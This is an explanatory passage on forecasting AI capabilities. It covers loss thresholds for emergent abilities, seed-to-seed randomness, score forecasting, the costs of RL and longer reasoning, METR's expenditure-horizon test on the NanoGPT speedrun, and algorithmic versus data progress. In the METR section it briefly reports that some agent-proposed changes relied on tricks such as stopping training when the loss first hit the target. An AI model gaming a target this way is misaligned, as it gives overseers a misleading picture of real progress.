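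Data, however, becomes a tighter constraint. A language model needs twice as much text to see the same number of examples of a skill that is half as common, so a shortage of text would hurt specialised abilities first. Michaud and colleagues' model of scaling could also be used to estimate when language models will learn a skill, based on how often that skill helps to predict the training text. That requires a list of skills, and they could extract only a tentative one, from the smallest Pythia model.

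### Thresholds of loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plots ability against loss instead of model size. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 tests, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training on more text.

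On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then improved. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher losses and present at lower ones.

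"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" also addresses the argument that the jumps come from how answers are scored. On MMLU and C-Eval, it replaced the all-or-nothing mark with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but the models were only becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning the right ones. A model that knows nothing can score 0.75 on a four-option question by giving each option a 25% chance, and the models did no better than that until their loss fell to about 2.2. This casts some doubt on the LaMDA result of Schaeffer and colleagues, which relied on the same score.

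Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve shows more a bend than a jump. The threshold's position is specific to the experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens. OpenAI has since linked certain abilities of its own models to specific levels of loss, but those levels can't be compared with 2.2 nats.

Knowing a loss threshold would help with forecasting only if researchers could find it before a model crossed it, and Du and colleagues had to train models on both sides of it. Small scaling exponents also make the compute needed to reach a threshold sensitive to where it lies. With an exponent of 0.178 on compute, a threshold 10% closer to the irreducible loss takes about 80% more compute to reach. Du and colleagues also warn that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

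### Chance differences between training runs

Nearly all of these curves have one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated runs many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed, with few runs in between.

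As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size would see a sudden jump at whichever size happened to produce the first success. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave an almost straight line and others a sharp break. Successful runs first appeared when models had three layers, so the ability did need a minimum size, but that size was well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

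Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the two groups of runs. They replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the runs still fell into two groups. Strict scoring therefore did not create the split, although scoring can exaggerate a difference between runs.

For a test closer to a real exam, they then took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset part of its final layers at random, and retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or above. At more than 20%, all of them scored roughly 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that score with only 10% MMLU questions.

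Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the jump mostly reflects whether a copy of the model had learned to answer with a multiple-choice letter. Some other apparent leaps in knowledge may also come from a model learning the format of the test.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside models when they gain an ability. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, but at unpredictable points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

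In the training run that Baherwani and colleagues traced, the probability of the correct number stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. At the same time, several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant token. Copying these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

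This is the most direct evidence that some jumps happen in the model and not in the scoring, because it identifies a part of the model whose change produces the ability. But the evidence comes from simple tasks and from models thousands of times smaller than current ones.

On an artificial task, the same researchers found that nudging the attention heads towards the correct pattern made a model learn smoothly and almost at once. A network that mixes information between tokens without attention heads also learned the pattern far better than a transformer. So the size at which an ability appears may depend as much on the method as on the task, and better methods could lower that size.

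Developers can't afford to repeat their largest training run ten times. If success at a given size depends partly on chance, a single model's performance, whether disappointing or impressive, is weaker evidence than it seems about the limits of scaling or what the next run will produce.

### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Several groups have tried to predict test scores directly. The best case for predictability comes from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple law to their scores:

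−log Q = A / C^α

The formula Q = exp(−A·C^(−α)) relates accuracy, Q, to training compute, C. A and α are constants for each test, and Q is rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived from all-or-nothing scoring, with compute in place of parameters and A in place of the answer's length. When fitted to the smaller runs, it predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about two percentage points over 12 tests. The error was largest, at 5.6 points, on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

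However, when Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve, they left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because such results were noisy. This excluded the runs from before the jump, so the law describes how a score grows once an ability has begun to show and can't reliably predict when the ability will appear. A factor of 6.7 also covers only a little over a year of growth at the recent pace.

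Earlier evidence was less encouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* reexamined 46 tasks from a previous study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret, or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring the loss could even reverse a conclusion. On one question-answering test, one training corpus seemed to produce better models at a given loss when researchers measured that loss on web pages, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code. Some of this irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up rather than from the models themselves. In one case, a trend appeared only when the models covered a wider range of losses.

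Averaging the loss over tokens may be part of the trouble. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different tokens. They trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks. Its inputs are the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens and the model's scores from the first fifth of its training run, and it predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

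The forecaster's average error was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score, had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss rather than a predicted one. So knowing a model's future loss exactly still left considerable uncertainty about its scores. On eight of ten well-known tests, a version of the forecaster that used only past scores beat one that also used the average loss.

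The forecaster needs data from the beginning of the run it predicts, so a developer can't use it before training starts to predict what a model will be able to do. Forecasts based on pretraining also miss the effect of later training on scores, which can be substantial, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

All of these methods also need an existing test and, in most cases, smaller models that can do part of it. The abilities that matter most for an intelligence explosion, such as carrying out a research project from start to finish, don't meet these conditions well. They involve many steps, and tests of them give little partial credit, so success rates could stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise within a model generation or two.

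## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add, and at what price

GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released about a year apart, predict text almost equally well. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o has a pretraining loss of about 0.904 nats and o3 about 0.902. But o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Epoch AI found that scores on the public index rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared. If the two scales are similar, the 22-point difference equals more than three years of progress at that pace.

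The comparison comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), the second stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, also gives figures for two other OpenAI models.

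| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used a larger pretraining run for GPT-4.5, which had a loss 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. o3 gained more than twice as many points with almost no change in loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the company's first reasoning model.

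Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress over that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. This conclusion probably understates pretraining's contribution, because matching a larger model's loss with a smaller model is also an advance, and a plot of loss against date doesn't show it.

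### How ability rises without better prediction

In RL, a model attempts a problem many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt, for instance by running the model's code. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what the author of a text wrote next, mistakes included, whereas RL rewards it for reaching a correct answer. Suppose a pretrained model can use a good method for some kind of problem but does so only one time in fifty, because most people who write about such problems use a worse one. RL can make the model usually choose the good method without making it any better at predicting what people will write. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so it doesn't reflect the gain.

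Longer reasoning works differently. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token it produces, so it can do very little if it has to answer a long sum immediately. If it writes out its working first, it gets another round of computing with every token and can refer back to its intermediate results. The written working is called a chain of thought, and the computing it takes is part of inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity either.

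Thinking for longer can't supply facts that a model never learned. A passage quoted by Willison (2024) gives the example of translating into a language with little written text. If the model doesn't know the language's idioms, it can't work them out by reasoning. Pretraining therefore still determines much of what the later stages can use.

RL and longer reasoning usually arrive together, because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate them by comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from. He credited RL with the improvement the reasoning model would show if it wrote no more than the original did, and credited longer reasoning with the rest. On a set of mock math competition problems, RL accounted for 4 percentage points and longer reasoning for 45. The exact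 split depends on drawing a straight trend line close to the bottom of the scale, where scores can't really follow one, but RL's share is still much smaller with a curved line. The split also understates the importance of RL, since the original model could not have used the longer reasoning without it.

### Progress at a fixed loss

A handful of OpenAI and Anthropic models can't show how much ability usually rises at a given loss. Ivanov estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each one, he measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model on text published after all the models' training data ended, adjusting for differences in how they split text into tokens. He then fitted a linear formula:

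score = a + b·(pretraining loss) + c·(release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly rise in the capability score among models with the same loss, is estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so c accounts for the 52% given earlier. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. The result barely changes whether loss is measured on web pages, code or other text, which is relevant because Ord had criticised OpenAI's plot for measuring loss only on code, which recent models see more of in training.

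The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time apart from the loss, including RL and longer reasoning, but also better examples for models to imitate and perhaps more practice on the kinds of question found in benchmarks. The 52% is therefore an estimate of progress outside pretraining, not of the return on RL compute, which the study doesn't measure. Restricting the sample to one developer shifts the estimate more than other changes do, though it stays within the error bars. Ivanov also doubts that the figure would hold if developers agreed to cap pretraining loss, since they would put more effort into everything else.

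### The price of longer reasoning

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted the score against the compute used in RL, the other against the compute used to answer questions. The horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but Ord worked out that each covered about a hundredfold range. In both charts the points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points to the score.

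A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord finds a similar slope for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of the exam, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. Scores for some other combinations of model and test level off earlier.

To see what such a line means in money, suppose an answer costs 10 cents at the 20% level.

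| Reasoning per question | Cost per question | Correct answers | Average cost of a correct answer | Cost of each additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 | |
| 10 times | $1 | 50% | $2 | $3 |
| 100 times | $10 | 80% | $12.50 | $30 |

Both tenfold steps add 30 percentage points, but the second costs ten times as much as the first. Whether the higher price is worth paying depends on how valuable the answer is. A company might well spend $30 to find a serious fault in its software, but few people would spend that much to solve one more competition problem.

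The line has to flatten as the score approaches 100%. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to the test's creator, François Chollet, as quoted by Willison. That is a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The result looks better when measured by errors, because the failure rate fell by nearly half.

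### Straight lines and S-curves in RL

The returns to RL compute look worse. In the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase raises the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, which is half the slope of the inference chart. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart from OpenAI's o3 launch supports this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* presents this as good news, saying that RL shows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining.

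Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve, after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after RL with compute C. R₀ is the share it solved before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model achieves half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B controls how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a model achieves 9% of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. The next tenfold increase in compute adds about 8% of the possible gain, and the one after that adds less than 1%. Near C_mid, the curve is almost straight with compute on a logarithmic axis, so Ord's lines may well be the middle of such a curve, as he suggests.

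Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training recipe change a model's ceiling, but many mainly affect how quickly the model approaches it. They used their fits to predict the later part of a run that lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. This kind of curve is less favourable than the power law for pretraining, because extra compute stops helping once the model is near its ceiling. But the ceiling depends on the model, the recipe and the set of problems, so developers who see a run levelling off can start again with harder problems or a better pretrained model.

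Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, reports RL gains that stayed log-linear over many thousands of training steps, starting from a model that had never seen examples of reasoning. Microsoft's team trained separate specialists for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one model that scored 97% on the 2025 AIME. The report shows that the gains need not fade early, but sustaining log-linear gains still requires exponentially more training, and a score of 97% leaves almost no room to measure further improvement on this exam.

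### Why the first gains were cheap

Ord thinks RL has succeeded despite such poor returns because developers started with almost no RL compute. He supposes that RL used about 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. The table applies those proportions to a model whose pretraining costs $100 million. He estimates that each tenfold increase in RL compute improves the model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens.

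| Spending on RL | Total training cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $101 million | |
| $10 million | $110 million | 9% |
| $100 million | $200 million | 82% |
| $1 billion | $1.1 billion | 450% |

Each step brings the same improvement, but the last one multiplies the cost of the whole project by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row, with as much compute in RL as in pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end cheap RL scaling.

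He also estimated how much more compute RL alone would need to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, each of which had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Earlier studies had found that using about 1,000 times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 100 times as much training compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, it would need about a million times as much compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

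Ord connects RL's shallow slope to how little a model learns from each attempt. Pretraining provides a correct answer for every token, but a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote 50,000 tokens before receiving it. He estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't explain the shallow slope. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same result, the line would shift sideways and keep its slope. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on, which might happen because attempts get longer. A model that writes ten times as much before it receives a reward needs ten times as much compute for each bit.

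The million-fold figure combines three rough exchange rates, and the one for RL comes mostly from one company's charts for a single exam. The argument that RL would eventually need a lot of compute is much stronger, because it depends only on the proportions in the table. Ord wrote before pretraining recovered in 2026, so continued progress since then doesn't show that he was wrong about RL. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that large-scale RL roughly doubled the pace of improvement once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. If so, both companies kept improving at the faster pace rather than getting only a single jump.

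### Whether people will pay for longer answers

Ord also worries that developers can't spread the cost of reasoning over all their users, as they can with the one-time cost of training, because they pay for reasoning on every question. A model that needs 30 times as many tokens is 30 times as expensive to run, however many customers it has. Leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them.

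In the discussion under his essay, Ord considered ordinary subscribers, who pay about $1 a day. If a GPT-sized improvement took 1,000 times as much inference, they would have to pay $1,000 a day, and he thought most people would pay no more than $10. Cheaper computing and better methods would then have to cut the cost by a factor of 100, which would take about four years at the roughly threefold yearly gain he assumed. He was less sure about businesses, some of which might pay far more for a somewhat better model.

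The commenter who pressed Ord on this made two objections. The first was that extra inference can't replace training, because a weaker model levels off at a lower score however long it runs. For example, GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both do a great deal of reasoning. The second was that models trained with more RL can complete longer and more valuable tasks, for which customers will pay more. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but he thought this supported his view, since users still have to pay for the reasoning.

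*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops the second objection. The cost per task can rise because a model uses more compute on the same work, or because it takes on larger tasks, for which people would also charge more. Redwood Research therefore proposes measuring the cost of using a model as a share of what a person would cost for the same task.

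Suppose people charge $100 an hour and last year's model did one-hour tasks for $5 each. If this year's model does ten-hour tasks for $50 each, spending per task has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 5% as much as a person. Task length and spending could both rise tenfold again next year without changing that share. If the ten-hour tasks cost $500 each instead, the share has risen to 50%, and one more doubling would make the model as expensive as a person.

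Redwood Research expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, and then much faster once the task is too hard for it. Past that point, in fields where answers are easy to check, doubling the length of a task might take eight times the compute, for example. The model's cost as a percentage of a person's would then quadruple with each doubling, from 5% to 20% to 80%, and the next doubling would make the model more expensive than the person. Better models can handle longer tasks before their costs start to grow faster than a person's. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this kind of improvement, which it considers sustainable. Exceptions include the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more compute relative to human cost.

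That remains a suspicion, because the graphs in the post use invented data. A reader suggested testing it by checking whether the cost of completing tasks doubles faster than their length does. If it does, models' price advantage over people is shrinking.

The two sides also rely on different evidence. Ord's factor of 30 comes from models answering the same exam questions before and after they learned to reason. The questions had not become longer, so this also counts as inference scaling under Redwood Research's definition. But the starting price was very low. Students have three hours for the 15 questions of the AIME, or 12 minutes each, which at $100 an hour is $20 of human time. Even the highest price in the earlier example, $10 a question, is half that. Spending can rise a long way from a few cents before it becomes unaffordable, but it can't do so repeatedly.

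In an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, the number of chips each AI researcher occupies matters more than the price. Longer reasoning makes each researcher more capable, but chips that can run 100,000 researchers who think briefly about each problem can run only 1,000 who think 100 times as long. Once training is over, RL doesn't reduce the number of researchers, because the improved model takes no more compute to run unless it also writes more.

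### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to compare AI systems and people on research, counting the full cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and people would make the same improvement. Agents usually do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because their returns diminish faster.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss (3.28 nats) as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records, which together brought a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. METR combined these figures with an AI model's estimates of the work behind the other records, and calculated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour,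 or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure stayed surprisingly steady while training time fell by about half.

METR then had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and on GPU time for experiments. GPU time made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5, with a speed-up of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

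The horizons depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement is estimated to cost people. At $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The measured speed-ups don't depend on this estimate, and they are small. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to adopt, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models. A few relied on tricks such as stopping training the first time the loss reached the target.

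METR attributes the quick fall in returns to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found most of those, running it again adds little, while people can still find the others. But the newer models kept improving roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount spent, into the thousands of dollars, while the older ones levelled off early. The experiment tested agents working alone, so it can't show how much they would speed up people who work with them.

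If agents' returns eventually stop falling faster than people's, the two curves will no longer cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

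## How much progress comes from better methods and data

A scaling law describes only one recipe, meaning a particular kind of network trained in a particular way on particular text, and a better recipe has a better curve. All the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun came from better recipes, since the hardware stayed the same.

Researchers express such gains as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a new method reaches any given loss with a third of the compute the old one needed. A run of 10²⁴ operations with the new method then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, because the old method would have needed that many to reach the same loss.

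### A shift or a steeper slope

With a scaling exponent of 0.178, a method that shifts the curve sideways by a factor of three lowers the reducible loss by 18%, whether the run is small or enormous. The advantage of a method with a steeper curve grows with compute. Suppose the old and new methods do equally well at some amount of compute C₀, and their exponents are κ_old and κ_new. To match a run of compute C with the new method, the old method needs

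C_old = C₀·(C/C₀)^(κ_new/κ_old)

The gain is C_old/C, which equals (C/C₀)^(κ_new/κ_old − 1). The table compares a constant threefold gain with a rise in the exponent from 0.067 to 0.093, the values Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and transformers.

| Compute, as a multiple of C₀ | Constant gain | Gain from the steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 3 times | 15 times |
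| 100,000 | 3 times | 87 times |
| 10 million | 3 times | 520 times |

At ten times C₀, the steeper method still looks less useful than the constant improvement, and below C₀ it is worse than the method it replaces. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might well reject it. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with compute in this way.

### The eight-month estimate

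The best-known measurement of progress in methods comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters and tokens with effective amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date:

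- N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀))
- D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute a year.

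Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so Ho and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to larger runs. In a separate breakdown, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

They were cautious about the 22,000 figure, since they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Their method can't distinguish the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text. It also assumes that progress shifts the scaling curve sideways without making it steeper. When they allowed the exponents to change over time, the formula fitted almost as well, so they couldn't tell from the data whether the curve had moved or become steeper. The economist Parker Whitfill later objected that the method treats all developers as equally skilled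 at a given date. Correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

Anson Ho returned to the subject two years later in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. But a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data, and that much of the rest came from a few old inventions that became more valuable as developers scaled up.

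### Looking for the gain by experiment

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by rebuilding older methods. They began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range from after each layer's main calculation to before it. Adam, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, saved a factor of 1.67 over the older one. A better way of encoding each token's position saved a factor of 1.44, and a new activation function, the formula a network applies to its internal values, saved a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

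Together, these changes save less compute than the separate estimates imply. Multiplying those estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM, predicts that the modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM at this loss, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car. The car might run worse than the Model T did because its other parts were not built for that engine, so someone judging by this test would overrate the modern engine.

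They then included other researchers' rough estimates for three improvements they had not tested: mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token (2 times), better data (3 times) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6 times). This brought the total to about 76 times, still only 1/290 of the figure they were trying to explain.

Larger runs accounted for most of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each family. The curve for a "retro" transformer, which lacked the main later refinements, had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. The refinements therefore barely changed the exponent, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed it a lot.

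The gain from switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between model size and data is also scale-dependent, though the switch doesn't simply replace one exponent with another. By their formula, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. These numbers are approximate because the calculation uses the faulty Chinchilla constants from 2022 and assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's advice.

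For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, the extrapolated gains since the LSTM are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's allocation | 352 times |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

An efficiency gain of 3,360 times is 11.7 doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 10.4 of them, or 88%. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same years is about 20 times. Efficiency therefore improved about 2.1-fold a year for developers who kept scaling up, but only about 1.3-fold a year for those who stayed at the small scale.

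The total is uncertain because it relies on extending the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's article calls heroic. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 times. Little has been published on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The share of the gain that depends on scale is less uncertain, since the two large changes account for most of the gain in all of these cases.

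That share may even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts networks as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating 7 times at 10²² operations and the other 20 times at 10²⁰.

Scale-dependence also makes it hard to say how fast methods are improving. Suppose a developer invents nothing new but trains a larger model every year with the same mixture-of-experts design. The developer's efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers using the constant twofold gain.

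In Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the speedrun provides a check with the data and approximate model size held fixed.

Efficiency there improved about 1.6-fold a year from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, almost entirely because contestants needed fewer operations rather than because they used the chips better. Some of the tricks probably work only for models of that size.

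### Better text or better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their results don't measure gains from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had argued that better text explains most of the measured gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, chosen to suit the tasks they care about. Two companies that label data for them, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Part of the gain comes from this focus on particular tasks. Millidge suspects that the older Llama 2 knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests for.

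Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to separate the effects of better methods and better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public data set, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest data set was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which was filtered from much larger web crawls with a classifier trained to pick out text likely to improve a model.

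Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding an effect for the data to an effect for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction in compute is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

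This is consistent with the finding about LSTMs, because the transformer had already replaced them by 2019. It suggests that the refinements published since then have mattered less than the training text, at least for small models.

The largest of these runs used about fifty million times less compute than the estimate for Grok 4. A run of that size needs only about six billion tokens by the Chinchilla ratio, so even OpenWebText was big enough. The experiment therefore compares the data sets mainly on quality. It captures little of the benefit of a larger data set, which matters a great deal to a developer who needs trillions of tokens.

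Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in larger models. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from the good parts of a dataset even when it also contains mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run then has to repeat many times. A study cited by Forethought found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The factor of 3.7 for model recipes, however, is probably too low. Much of the research behind them stops large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small experiments don't measure that benefit because they don't run into those problems.

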